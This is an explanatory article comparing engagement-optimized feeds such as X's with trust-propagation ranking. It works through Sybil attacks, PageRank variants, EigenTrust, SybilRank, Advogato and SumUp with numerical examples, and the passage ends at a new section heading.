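# Ranking content by trust instead of engagement: how far it withstands fake accounts

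## What does it mean to rank by trust, and why do fake accounts matter?

Ranking by trust means ordering posts, pages or comments by how trusted the accounts behind them are. A service, or a single user, starts by naming a few accounts it assumes are honest. Trust passes from these accounts along the links they have made, such as follows or accepted friend requests, then along the links of the accounts it reaches, until every account has a score. Computer scientists call this trust propagation. The score determines how much an account's votes and posts count. The best-known related method is PageRank, the link-based score used in Google's early search engine.

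Most large social networks instead practice engagement optimization, which means they order content by predicted clicks, replies, shares or viewing time. Trust propagation is interesting as a replacement because it might withstand an operator who runs thousands of fake accounts and might remove the need to predict what people will click on.

### How a feed orders posts

X, formerly Twitter, offers the best view of an engagement-optimized feed, since the company has published much of its code. When a user opens the "For You" feed, the software first gathers a pool of candidate posts, some 1,700 of them in the 2025 version, as Bekavac and Mayer found in *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026). A machine-learning model then estimates how likely this particular user is to react to each post in various ways. In the notes to its May 2026 code release, X (2026) lists fifteen such reactions. Likes, replies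 and reposts are among them, and so are lingering on a post, muting its author and reporting it. The score of a post is a weighted sum:

Score = Σ weight × P(action)

X weights each reaction by how much it judges the reaction to be worth, with positive weights for reactions it wants and negative ones for blocks, mutes and reports. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives the 2023 weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. In the weights X published in August 2026, the reply is cut to 5.0. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a flood warning, a 2% chance of reposting it and a 1% chance of replying to it. On the 2023 weights, and leaving out other reactions, the warning scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 1.0 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.205. X then ranks posts by score, with some later adjustments, such as spreading out posts by the same author.

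A vote count adds up the reactions a post has already received, so it needs no prediction. The feed-building system in *Bonsai* (2025), for example, blends several rankings, one of which scores posts by likes + 3 × reposts + 2 × replies.

### What a thousand accounts can do

Suppose that 2,000 people have seen the flood warning, and it has received 200 likes, 40 reposts and 20 replies. Under the *Bonsai* formula, it scores 360 points. An advertisement for counterfeit pills has reached 1,000 people and received ten likes, one repost and one reply, so it scores 15 points. If the seller opens a thousand accounts and each one likes, reposts and replies to the advertisement once, the advertisement gains 6,000 points. Only 58 such accounts would be needed to overtake the warning.

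Predicted engagement is harder to attack because the score depends on who is viewing the post. But the predictions rely on records of past behavior, which fake accounts can add to. According to Li and Gao, the 2023 ranking model used several thousand features of the user, the author, the post and earlier engagement. Suppose a much cruder model uses the share of past viewers who reacted as the chance that the next viewer will. Before the attack, the advertisement scores about 0.02, a tenth of the warning's score. Afterwards, it has 2,000 viewers, of whom about half liked it, about half reposted it and about half replied, and it scores about 7.5. Cutting only the reply weight, to 5.0, lowers its score to about 3.3, but also lowers the warning's score to 0.12.

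X's real model is surely harder to fool than this one, since it draws on each viewer's own history, and X also filters out posts that its classifiers mark as spam. But those defenses are separate from the weighted sum, which doesn't distinguish a thousand people from one person with a thousand accounts. Because mutes and reports carry negative weights, fake accounts can also use them to push the flood warning down.

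### The Sybil attack

A Sybil attack is an attempt to gain influence in a system by creating many accounts. A Sybil account is one of many that a single operator secretly runs, whether by hand, by script or with a language model. The standard term comes from John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) and refers to a book about a patient with sixteen personalities, according to Yu's *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks* (2011).

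Douceur had peer-to-peer networks in mind, in which a computer might store copies of a file on several strangers' machines to avoid depending on any one of them. If those strangers are really one machine, the file still depends on a single machine. He asked how a participant who knows others only through their messages could tell that two of them are distinct. It can rely on a trusted agency, its own tests, or the word of participants it has already accepted. Without a trusted agency, only the last two options remain, and Douceur proved two limits on each.

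A test works only if it demands something that one participant could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a short time. An attacker with a thousand times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can therefore pass as a thousand participants. Harder puzzles do not help, because they shut out the weakest honest machines first. The tests must also happen simultaneously, because otherwise the attacker can use the same machine to solve puzzles under one name after another, without limit. A service that people join at all hours can hardly test everyone at once.

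Requiring existing participants to vouch for newcomers doesn't stop fake accounts either. If a newcomer needs ten participants to vouch for it, an attacker with ten accepted identities can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with the least possible resources can exploit honest participants who run their tests at different times. It shows a different identity to each group of ten, and each group vouches for the one it tested. With 10,000 honest participants, one weak machine can get 1,000 identities accepted. Douceur concluded that only a central authority can rule the attack out in practice. Without one, participants would need nearly equal resources and would all have to run their tests at the same moment, and he thought no large system could meet those conditions.

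A company like X does not escape this result by running the servers and issuing every account. The authority Douceur had in mind vouches that each identity belongs to a different entity, and owning the servers doesn't tell a company whether that is true. Yu makes this point about Amazon's product ratings and discusses cheap substitutes for such an authority. In 2011, an attacker could get CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from programs, solved for a few dollars per thousand. A limit of one account per internet address locks out people who share an address, and does not stop an attacker who controls a whole block of them. Judging accounts by how they look has become harder since then, because generative AI can supply realistic profile pictures, biographies and posts, as Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan note in *Graph-Based Fake Account Detection* (2025). Certifying every user could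 in principle end the problem, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that someone would have to check uniqueness by hand or in person, and that the certifier would also have to find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

Douceur's proofs cover only tests of participants' resources and counts of how many others vouch for an identity, in a model that deliberately excludes direct links between participants. They don't apply to a system built on information about who knows whom and the assumption that some of those ties are hard to fake.

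### Accounts are free, links are not

That assumption is the basis of trust graphs, which are networks whose nodes are accounts or pages and whose links count as statements of trust. An operator can open a fake account alone but needs an honest person's consent to get a link from them. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan write that a fake account controls its own profile and posts but has little or no control over its position among real accounts, because the people it sends requests to decide whether to accept them.

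In a small example network, Ana, Ben and Chloe are all friends with one another, and so are Dev, Ema and Farid. Chloe is also friends with Dev, and Ben with Ema. These six accounts and the eight links among them form the honest region. An attacker then opens a thousand accounts and links every one of them to every other, creating 499,500 links with almost no effort. One of the fake accounts sends friend requests to all six people, and only Farid accepts. His link to the fake account is an attack edge, meaning a link between an honest account and one the attacker controls. The number of attack edges is e_A, which equals 1 in this example.

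If the operator opens another 9,000 accounts, e_A is still 1. The number of attack edges depends on how many honest people the attacker wins over, not on how many accounts the attacker owns, which Yu treats as the central insight of the approach. Adding fake accounts also makes the boundary between the two regions easier to see, because it lowers the ratio of links across the boundary to accounts cut off by it. Inside the honest region, the weakest split is between Ana's trio and Farid's, with two links for three accounts, or 0.67. At Farid's attack edge, the ratio is one link for a thousand accounts, and after the expansion it is one for ten thousand.

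The pattern alone does not show which side is honest, because the operator could arrange six fake accounts into an exact copy of the friends' network. The system therefore needs a seed, a node that it assumes to be honest and from which trust starts. If Ana is the seed, trust flows from her to her friends and on to theirs, and it can reach the operator only through Farid. If nine units of trust arrive at Farid's account and it divides them equally among its three contacts, Dev, Ema and the fake account, the operator gets three units from that round, no matter how many fake accounts share them.

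Much depends on what counts as a link. In Yu's model, a link is a real-world relationship, such as one between colleagues or relatives, that both people confirm outside the system. A follow on a public platform is a much weaker sign of trust, and some users follow back anyone who follows them. Direction also matters. Any fake account can follow Ana, so doing so should earn it no trust; only links from honest people to the attacker's accounts carry trust to them. If those links are cheap to obtain, e_A grows with the attacker's budget and the asymmetry shrinks.

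### Removing fake accounts or limiting them

*Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses* (Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two ways to use such a graph against Sybil accounts, detection and tolerance. Detection labels each account as Sybil or honest, so that the service can block the Sybils and count everyone else's votes as usual. Tolerance limits what accounts can do without labeling them. The aim is that a person with a thousand accounts should have no more influence than they would with one.

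In the example, a detection algorithm would look for a place where very few links join two parts of the network, such as Farid's attack edge, and discard everything beyond it. This works as long as only attackers are so thinly connected. A village choir of twenty people may also be connected to the wider network by a single friendship, and the algorithm may discard the choir too. Yu considers a moderate rate of such errors acceptable, because a recommendation system that wrongly rejects a fifth of its honest users still has the votes of the other 80%. That reasoning is fair for a vote count but poor for a public feed, where the rejected fifth lose their audience altogether.

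A tolerance scheme gives each link a limited amount of credit. SumUp, a voting system that Viswanath and colleagues discuss, accepts a vote only if it can find a path of links with unspent credit between the voter and the account that collects the votes. If Farid's attack edge has one unit of credit, the thousand accounts can cast only one vote in total. The choir is also limited to one vote if its only link to the outside has the same credit. Tolerance still penalizes honest people with few connections, but it reduces their influence, whereas detection might remove them.

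Sybil detection and ranking by trust are similar. Viswanath and colleagues observe that the detection schemes all rank accounts from the viewpoint of a trusted account, then count every account below a chosen cut-off as a Sybil. Ranking a feed by trust means using the scores as weights instead of applying a cut-off.

### Three tests

Whether ranking by trust could replace engagement optimization depends on three questions. The first is whether trust propagation can bound the influence of fake accounts. A good bound would depend on the number of attack edges, e_A, and would limit the attacker's total share of trust or votes regardless of how many fake accounts the attacker creates. It would also have to hold when the attacker chooses where to place those edges and when e_A is in the thousands.

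Even a perfect defense against Sybils would not guarantee that ranking by trust puts good content first. Ana is honest, but she may be dull or mistaken, and a careful reporter who joined yesterday has no links and so no trust. A trust score describes an account's position in a network, and how well that position predicts the quality of a post has to be tested.

A feed can use trust and still depend on engagement signals, which are worth avoiding if they distort what people see. According to Nature Asia (2026), a study by Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues found that X's algorithmic feed showed more conservative and activist posts and demoted traditional news outlets. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2025 code computed a reputation score by running PageRank over the follow graph, but the score affected the feed only as an input to the model that predicts engagement. A service could instead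 weight each like by the trust of the person who gave it, which requires no prediction but still relies on likes. If a service ignores reactions entirely, two posts by the same author get the same score, because trust belongs to accounts, and the service needs another way to order them.

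## How does a random walk turn links into a ranking?

PageRank scores each web page by the share of time an imaginary "random surfer" spends on it. The surfer opens a page, follows one of its links at random, does the same on the next page, and never stops. Pages with many incoming links come up often, and a link from a page that comes up often brings more visits than a link from an obscure one. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), an early description of the method, already includes the random surfer.

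By links alone, the surfer could get stuck on a page that has none, or in a loop of pages that link only to one another. So at every step there is a small chance, the reset probability ε, that the surfer jumps to a page picked at random from the whole web. A typical value is 0.15, or one jump about every seven steps, according to Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*. In a web of n pages, the score r of a page v is then

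r(v) = ε/n + (1 − ε) × Σ r(u)/d(u)

The sum runs over every page u that links to v, and d(u) is the number of links on u. Since each score depends on others, a computer starts from a guess and applies the equation to all pages repeatedly until the scores settle.

The term ε/n gives every page some score just for existing. Suppose a network has three honest accounts and 1,001 Sybils, with no links between the two groups. Of every 1,004 jumps, 1,001 land on a Sybil, so the Sybils end up with 99.7% of the total score. *Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* (Farach-Colton et al., 2019) proves that any method without a list of trusted nodes has this flaw, because it cannot distinguish a network from an attacker's copy of it.

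### Starting from a seed

Personalized PageRank sends every jump back to a chosen seed. In the equation, the seed's jump term becomes ε instead of ε/n, and every other account's becomes zero. Several seeds share ε. An account now scores zero unless a path of links leads to it from a seed.

In a network of four accounts, the seed s links to a and b, a links to s, b links to s and x, and x links to s. With ε = 0.15, s passes on 85% of its score and divides it between two links, so a and b each get 0.425 times the score of s. Since b also has two links, x gets 0.425 times the score of b. The four scores add up to 1, so s gets 0.492, a and b get 0.209 each, and x gets 0.089.

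Now suppose x belongs to an operator. The operator removes x's link to s and links x only to a set of Sybils, each of which links back to x. A walk can still enter this group through b, but it can leave only by resetting.

| Account | x links back to s | x links only to its Sybils |
|---|---|---|
| s | 0.492 | 0.327 |
| a | 0.209 | 0.139 |
| b | 0.209 | 0.139 |
| x | 0.089 | 0.213 |
| x's Sybils, together | none | 0.181 |

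The group as a whole holds 0.394, more than the seed. To see where this number comes from, let F be the trust that enters a closed group at each step and G the trust the group holds. At each step, the group keeps a share 1 − ε of what it has and gains F. Once the scores have settled, G = F + (1 − ε)G, and therefore

G = F/ε

With ε = 0.15, a closed group multiplies the trust that enters it at each step by about 6.7. b sends 0.425 × 0.139 = 0.059 into the group at each step, so the group's total trust is 0.059/0.15 = 0.394. The number of Sybils does not appear in the equation, so the operator gets the same total with one Sybil as with ten thousand.

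Farach-Colton and colleagues explain the same limit in terms of the walk. A walk that enters the group stays there until its next reset, about 1/ε steps later on average, so someone who takes over an account can raise its score by a factor of at most about 1/ε. That would cap x's score at 0.089/0.15 = 0.59. The operator gets less than that because x no longer returns any trust to s, so b has less to pass on.

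The operator's main account also gains, from 0.089 to 0.213, and this takes only one Sybil. In a large network, where an account's own links hardly change what flows into it from the rest of the network, a loop of two accounts multiplies the main account's score by 1/(1 − 0.85²), or about 3.6. Hopcroft and Sheldon put the usual gain from this trick at three to four times. They propose scoring an account by the chance that a walk reaches it before the first reset. Later visits don't count, so loops don't raise the score. For x, that chance is 0.394 wherever x places its own links.

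Their score protects the ranking of a single account better than a vote. If x links to a Sybil, which links to a second, and so on, a walk that reaches one account in the chain has an 85% chance of reaching the next. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) calls this a "serial attack". The scores along a very long chain add up to 0.394/0.15, or 2.6, so an operator who votes with every account gets the factor of 6.7 back.

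### Links that carry more or less trust

So far, each account has divided its trust equally among its links. EigenTrust lets an account give some links a larger share than others. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) introduced it for file-sharing networks, where people download files from strangers' computers, called peers, and some peers supply fake files.

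Each peer keeps a tally for every other peer, which is the number of satisfactory downloads from that peer minus the number of unsatisfactory ones. If Ana has had eight good files and two bad ones from Ben, three good and one bad from Chloe, and one good and five bad from Dev, her tallies are 6, 2 and −4. EigenTrust turns negative tallies into zero and divides the rest by their sum, so Ana's local trust is 0.75 in Ben, 0.25 in Chloe and 0 in Dev. This step, normalization, prevents a malicious peer from giving its friends a rating of a million, because everyone has one unit of trust to give. But it also discards information, because Ana gives Dev the same zero as a peer she has never downloaded from.

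Ana has never dealt with Ema, so she asks Ben and Chloe about her and weights their answers by how much she trusts each of them. If Ben's local trust in Ema is 0.4 and Chloe's is 0.8, Ana gets 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5. She can also ask their acquaintances, which means multiplying by the table of everyone's local trust once more. After enough multiplications, all peers get the same list of scores, and multiplying again doesn't change it. Mathematicians call such a list an eigenvector, hence the name.

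A group of malicious peers who trust only one another would act as a trap here too. Kamvar and colleagues therefore name a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers, and mix them in at every round:

t(new) = (1 − a) × Cᵀt + a × p

In this formula, t is the list of scores, C is the table of local trust, and Cᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. The list p divides one unit among the pre-trusted peers, and a is a constant below 1. The calculation is personalized PageRank with weighted links, where the pre-trusted peers are the seeds and a is the reset probability. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

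The limit of 1/ε still applies, and attackers can still raise their scores within it. Traupman (2007), in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, simulated a market that used EigenTrust and let attackers trade links with their own Sybils. Attackers with 50 Sybils more than doubled their own scores, though each extra Sybil helped less than the one before. The number of Sybils makes no difference in a group that is already closed, but it does for a trader who also has links to honest partners. The trader loses trust through those links, and adding Sybils diverts more of the walk away from them.

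### Stopping before the walk forgets

SybilRank takes a different approach to the trap: it has no resets and simply stops the walk early. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (2012), designed it for networks in which friendship is mutual, and tried it at Tuenti, then the largest in Spain. It works as follows:

1. Staff inspect some accounts by hand and choose honest ones as seeds. The seeds share a fixed amount of trust equally.
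2. In each round, every account divides all its trust equally among its friends, and its new trust is whatever its friends send it. The total stays the same.
3. The rounds stop after about log n of them, where n is the number of accounts. With logarithms to base 2, that is 20 rounds for a million accounts and 30 for a billion.
4. The algorithm divides each account's trust by its number of friends and sorts the accounts by the result.

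If the rounds went on forever, the choice of seeds would stop mattering. Trust would settle in proportion to the number of friends, so an account with d friends in a network of m links would hold d/2m of the total, whether it was honest or not. The number of rounds this takes is the mixing time. SybilRank depends on a difference between two mixing times. Trust spreads evenly through a well-connected honest region within a few rounds, but takes much longer to even out over the whole network if there are few attack edges for it to cross. After log n rounds, the honest accounts have roughly their final shares and a little more, while the Sybils have yet to receive most of theirs.

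Cao and colleagues illustrate this with five honest accounts, four Sybils and one attack edge. Two honest seeds begin with 324 units of trust each, or 648 in total. After four rounds, the Sybils together hold 98 units. Trust per friend ranges from 30 to 48 for the honest accounts and from about 5 to 18 for the Sybils, so every honest account ranks above every Sybil. The honest account at the attack edge scores lowest of the five. After more than 50 rounds, the Sybils hold 297 units and all nine accounts have 27 units per friend, so the ranking no longer separates honest accounts from Sybils.

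The last step divides each account's trust by its number of friends because accounts with more friends collect more trust. Without this division, a well-connected Sybil could outrank an honest person with only three friends. Cao and colleagues rejected resets to random accounts, which would give Sybils trust in every round, and resets to the seeds, which would favor Sybils near a seed. Either kind of reset would also make the scores settle so fast that stopping early would gain nothing.

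Stopping the walk early may also leave honest people far from any seed with too little trust. Cao and colleagues reduce this risk by dividing the network into communities with a standard algorithm and placing seeds in each of the major ones. For Tuenti's 11 million accounts, this required inspecting only about a hundred.

In *Communities, Random Walks, and Social Sybil Defense* (2014), Alvisi, Clement and colleagues treat both designs as collections of walks that begin at a seed, which makes them easier to compare. SybilRank's walks all have the same length, while those of personalized PageRank vary and average 1/ε steps. With ε = 0.15, only 4% of walks follow 20 links before they reset, so the scores mostly describe the seed's neighborhood. To cover a whole community, Alvisi and colleagues set ε to 1 divided by ten times the community's mixing time. If that time is 20 steps, ε is 0.005,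 and a closed group multiplies the trust that enters it by 200 instead of 6.7. Fake accounts therefore gain more from trapping walks that are long enough to reach distant honest people, and the defense then depends almost entirely on how rarely walks cross an attack edge.

### From accounts to posts

None of these algorithms scores a post. With likes weighted by trust, the score is:

Score of a post = Σ trust of the accounts that liked it

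Under this rule, an attacker gains nothing by splitting its influence across more accounts. The operator of x can like a post with one Sybil or with a thousand, and the post gets 0.394 either way, because the accounts only divide a fixed total. Nasrulin and colleagues call a system Sybil tolerant if the gain from Sybils, relative to what the attacker earned honestly, stays below some constant however many Sybils there are. Personalized PageRank has such a constant because of its resets, but the resets also make it less accurate.

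An attacker's share of trust can be bounded and still be large. In the four-account network, the operator has 0.394, more than the 0.278 that a and b have together, because half of b's links lead to the attacker. In a large network, one attack edge matters far less. Suppose that an average honest account has one unit of trust and 100 links, and that the seller of counterfeit pills has won over one such account. That account sends 0.85/100 = 0.0085 units across the attack edge at each step, and the closed group of fake accounts behind the edge holds 0.0085/0.15 = 0.057 units. The seller's thousand fake likes therefore add 0.057 to the advertisement's score, while the flood warning's 200 likes add 200 to its score. To match the warning with Sybils alone, the seller would need about 3,500 attack edges.

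A service could instead set a cutoff and give every account above it one full vote. A well-connected person would then count for no more than a shy one, but an operator could gain votes by splitting trust among more accounts. With a cutoff of 0.01 in the four-account network, x can support 18 Sybils above the cutoff, giving the operator 19 votes against three honest ones. With a cutoff of 0.001, x can support 181. The operator gains more votes the further the cutoff lies below the average score, and it has to lie well below for most honest people to keep their vote. In a network of a million people with a cutoff at a tenth of the average, an operator with 1% of the trust could run up to 100,000 voting accounts.

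SybilRank limits this damage without removing it. Cao and colleagues prove that if attack edges fall at random in a fast-mixing network, the number of Sybils that rank above honest accounts is at most on the order of log n for each attack edge. Any cutoff that admits the honest accounts ranked below those Sybils also admits the Sybils. Rewarding only the top of the list has the same weakness. Under one policy that Nasrulin and colleagues describe, the ten highest-ranked accounts receive all the rewards, so an attacker gains by spreading trust over several accounts that just make the list.

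Farach-Colton and colleagues point out that a lone seed in personalized PageRank always holds at least a fraction ε of the total trust. If votes were weighted by trust, with ε = 0.15, the seed's likes would carry at least 15% of all the voting weight in the network. Using more seeds would reduce each one's share. SybilRank's final scores are much more even, but they make poor weights because dividing trust by number of friends favors accounts with few friends. An honest person with 100 friends would vote with a hundredth of their trust, while a Sybil whose only friend is the operator's main account would vote with all of its trust. The operator's total voting weight would still be limited, because every account has at least one friend, but the limit could be a hundred times higher relative to honest votes. Votes should therefore be weighted by trust before this division.

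Newcomers are a problem under either rule because they start with no trust. Kamvar and colleagues faced a version of this problem when deciding how peers should use the scores. When simulated peers always downloaded from the most trusted source, one peer out of twenty was heading toward serving almost every request it could answer. When they chose sources at random in proportion to trust, the busiest peer served 8%. To let new peers build a reputation, the researchers also gave simulated peers a 10% chance of choosing a source with no trust. A feed could similarly reserve some of its space for unknown authors. An operator who floods the network with new accounts could take most of that space, but none of the rest of the feed.

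## How can limits on flow cap the votes of fake accounts?

Maximum flow works with whole votes, whereas a random walk splits trust into ever smaller shares. Each link can carry a limited number of votes, called its capacity, and a vote uses up one unit of capacity on every link it crosses to reach the account collecting the votes. The maximum flow is the largest number of votes that can reach that account without exceeding any link's capacity.

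In the network of six friends, suppose Ana collects the votes on a post and every link has a capacity of one. The operator's thousand Sybils then get at most one vote past Farid's attack edge. A cut is a set of links that separates two parts of a network, and the maximum flow between those parts equals the capacity of the smallest cut. Here, the smallest cut between the Sybils and Ana is Farid's attack edge. If Ema also accepted a friend request from the operator, the cut would have a capacity of two, and the operator could cast two votes.

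The same rule restricts honest voters. Ana has only two friends, so at most two votes can reach her even if everyone votes, and one of the two may come from a Sybil. Raising the capacity of every link to three would let six votes through, but three of them could be the operator's. A useful system must give links near the collector a high capacity and attack edges a low one, without knowing which links are attack edges.

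### Advogato

Early work used flow to decide whom to accept, rather than which votes to count. *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification* (Levien and Aiken, 1998) proposed a flow calculation for deciding which certificates of cryptographic keys to believe. Levien's draft thesis, *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* (2004), then argued that a system should judge all accounts at once, so that they compete for a limited supply of trust. If the system instead judges each account separately and accepts one with only three supporters, an attacker who takes over those three can make them certify a fake account in exactly the same way. The system cannot tell the two accounts apart, so the attacker can add a thousand more fake accounts by the same method.

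In this design the limits apply to accounts instead of links. An account's capacity shrinks with its distance from the seed. On Levien's website, Advogato, the seed had a capacity of 800, accounts one or two links away had 200, and accounts three links away had 50, according to Ruderman (2004), in *A comparison of two trust metrics*. An account that receives trust spends one unit on its own acceptance and can pass the rest to accounts it has certified. If a member with a capacity of 50 certifies one of the operator's accounts, at most 49 of the operator's accounts can get in through that member. When several members make this mistake, their limits add up:

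Sybils accepted ≤ Σ (c(x) − 1)

The sum runs over every member x who has certified one of the operator's accounts, and c(x) is that member's capacity.

Levien launched Advogato in November 1999 as a community site for free software developers. Its members rated one another, whereas Slashdot's readers rated posts (Salon, 2000). Advogato members could certify each other as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master, and the site ran the flow calculation once for each level. Accepted members could post articles and comments. Levien reported that the trust graph had more than 1,000 active accounts and that the site had very little spam or trolling. He called this evidence anecdotal, and a site of that size may not have attracted many spammers.

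Advogato's calculation gives a yes-or-no result, which suits deciding who may post. Ruderman thought PageRank's graded scores were better for ranking. Levien also kept the two tasks apart, and in July 2002 Advogato began running a separate engine for metadata, which could include opinions about songs (Levien 2002, *Attack Resistant Trust Metric Metadata HOWTO*).

Ruderman found a flaw in the proof behind the formula. The proof uses members' capacities after the attack, which an attacker can raise. In his example, capacity falls with each link, from 400 to 100, 25, 8, 2 and 1. The attacker persuades one member with a capacity of 400 and 400 distant members with a capacity of 1 to certify fake accounts. If fooling a member takes as many units of effort as the member's capacity, the attack takes 800 units, and the formula seems to allow 399 fake accounts. But the attacker can use a fake account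 certified by the first member to certify the 400 distant members. This puts them two links from the first member, so their capacities rise from 1 to 25, and the limit rises to 399 + 400 × 24 = 9,999.

That many Sybils would get in only if enough trust flowed from the seed. With a seed capacity of 800, the site could accept no more than 800 accounts of any kind. Still, the attack lets an attacker's gain grow out of proportion to the effort. In a blog post, *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, Ruderman says that the gain can grow with the square of the effort. PageRank with a trusted seed does not have this problem, because the attacker's gain depends on the scores that the fooled pages had before the attack.

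The assumption that well-placed members are hard to fool was also doubtful. Somebody opened an account called "rms", pretending to be Richard Stallman, a leader of the free software movement, and 288 members certified it as a Master. One of them was fairly sure that the account was fake but certified it as a tribute to the real Stallman. The flow calculation could limit how many accounts got in through "rms", but it could not correct the members' judgment.

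### SumUp

SumUp uses flow to count votes. Tran, Min and colleagues (2009), in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, designed it for sites such as Digg and YouTube, where Advogato's method would deny most users a vote because it accepts only a small set of accounts. SumUp instead works out afresh, for every post, which votes to count:

1. The site chooses a trusted account as the vote collector. It can use one collector for everyone, which produces a single ranking, or let each reader be their own collector, which produces a personal one.
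2. The collector hands out a number of tickets, dividing them equally among its links. Each account that receives tickets keeps one and divides the rest among its links to accounts one step farther from the collector, until none are left.
3. A link's capacity is the number of tickets that passed along it plus one, except that the collector's own links get no extra unit. The accounts that received tickets form an "envelope" around the collector. Beyond the envelope, every link has a capacity of one.
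4. SumUp looks for a path with unused capacity from each voter to the collector, and discards votes for which it finds none.
5. The number of tickets starts at 100. If the votes collected exceed half the number of tickets, SumUp doubles the tickets and repeats the count.

With Ana as the collector, a handful of tickets is enough to see the effect:

| | Capacity one everywhere | Four tickets | Six tickets |
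|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's links to Ben and Chloe | 1 each | 2 each | 3 each |
| Ben–Ema and Chloe–Dev | 1 each | 2 each | 3 each |
| Farid's links to Dev and Ema | 1 each | 1 each | 2 each |
| Farid's link to the operator | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Most votes Ana can collect | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Most Sybil votes among them | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Four tickets let Ana collect twice as many votes without giving the operator an extra vote. With six tickets, the envelope extends past Farid to include the operator's account, which also raises the capacity of the attack edge.

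In a large network the envelope can stay small because few people vote on any one post. On Digg, 99% of popular stories had fewer than 4,000 votes, which is about 1% of the number of active users. If attack edges fall at random, nearly all of them lie outside the envelope and carry one vote each. Tran and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the average is close to one vote per attack edge if the network is well connected and only a small share of its users vote.

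A limit of one vote per attack edge is simple but not especially tight. When likes were weighted by personalized PageRank, in a network where people had 100 links each, the seller of counterfeit pills needed about 3,500 attack edges to match the flood warning's 200 likes. With SumUp, the seller would need only about 200, because each of a person's links can carry a full vote instead of a fraction of their trust.

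### Tests on real networks

Tran and colleagues tested SumUp on the networks of YouTube (446,000 accounts) and Flickr (1.5 million), and on an artificial network of 3 million accounts. They added ten hostile accounts to each network and gave each hostile account links from ten randomly chosen honest accounts, for 100 attack edges in all. The attacker got about one bogus vote per attack edge, even when a tenth of the honest users voted. SumUp counted more than 90% of the honest votes when under 1% of users voted, and more than 80% when a tenth did.

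For comparison, the researchers ran SybilLimit on the YouTube network, and it let through about 30 bogus votes per attack edge. SybilLimit decides which accounts to accept, rather than which votes to count. It improves on SybilGuard, in which each account sends out a long random route and accepts a stranger only if their two routes meet. Routes that cross the same link in the same direction merge permanently, so only a limited number of distinct routes can emerge from the Sybils behind one attack edge. Yu, Gibbons and colleagues (2008) reported in *SybilLimit* that, in a simulated network of a million people, SybilGuard accepted nearly 2,000 Sybils per attack edge and SybilLimit about ten.

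SybilLimit admits the same number of Sybils no matter how few people vote, while SumUp opens only as much capacity as a particular post needs. This difference explains most of SumUp's advantage. Tran, Li and colleagues (2010) later presented Gatekeeper, a system for accepting accounts, in *Brief Announcement*. With k attack edges, Gatekeeper admits at most on the order of log k Sybils per attack edge, whereas SybilLimit's limit grows with the size of the whole network.

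An unlucky collector can do much worse than SumUp's average. In another simulation, the collector has four links, including one attack edge, and 400 honest people vote on each post. The attack edge receives a quarter of the tickets. Bogus votes also count toward the total that triggers a doubling, so the number of tickets rises to 3,200. The operator casts 800 votes, twice as many as the honest voters combined.

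To fix this, Tran and colleagues let the collector mark votes as bad. SumUp then adds a penalty to every link on the path to the voter. Penalizing only the last link would not help, because the operator could easily replace the fake account at the end of it. Each bad vote adds less to the penalty of a high-capacity link, because such links tend to be near the collector and will carry some bad votes even if they connect honest accounts. In later rounds, accounts pass fewer tickets along penalized links, and SumUp removes any link whose penalty exceeds five.

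In the simulation, one round of feedback reduces the attack edge's weight to a fifth of the weight of each of the collector's other links. Its share of the tickets falls from a quarter to a sixteenth, and the operator's votes fall from 800 to 97. After 12 rounds, SumUp has removed 90% of the attack edges, and after another ten it has removed the rest. It keeps more than 80% of the honest votes throughout. Because honest people can lose links too, SumUp slowly restores the ones it has removed, which also gives the operator another chance to cast fake votes.

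The repair works only if the collector can recognize a bad vote, which is easy when the vote is for a corrupted file but hard when it is for a misleading article. Tran and colleagues advise a collector who acts for a whole site to mark votes as bad only on objective grounds. If the collector doesn't mark bad votes, an operator with 100 attack edges can keep casting about 100 votes on every post.

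### Replaying the votes on Digg

Digg was a news site whose users voted stories onto the front page. Tran and colleagues gathered its votes from December 2004 to September 2008, including those on 137,480 front-page stories. They then asked which votes SumUp would have counted before each story reached the front page. They used follows between users as the trust graph and Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, as the collector.

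Since SumUp had kept at least 90% of honest votes in the earlier tests, the researchers treated a much lower share as a sign of attack. SumUp collected under half of the votes on 800 front-page stories, under 40% on 300, under 30% on 131 and under 20% on 41. The researchers inspected 30 stories from each group and found no obvious attack in 15 from the largest group, 14 from each of the middle two and 10 from the smallest. Some of the others were advertisements or obscure political articles. The most common warning sign was that more than 30% of a story's votes came from accounts registered on the day it was submitted.

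Those new accounts might have been Sybils or real people the author had asked to join and vote. SumUp treats both alike, because it has no path to an account that nobody follows. Only 15% of Digg's accounts belonged to the main connected part of the follow network, but they cast 88% of the votes. For most of the suspicious stories, an unusually large share of votes came from the other 85%.

Other evidence did not depend on SumUp's own count. Digg's users could "bury" a story they disliked. Among 5,794 front-page stories with bury data, those with a lower share of collected votes later received more buries. On five stories, the researchers also found about 30 voters linked to a single account. These voters had similar usernames, and their accounts were all created on the day of the story. The replay therefore picked up real manipulation, along with many stories that may have been innocent.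 It could not measure how SumUp would fare against an operator trying to defeat it, because Digg users at the time did not need follows to vote.

### Payments as links

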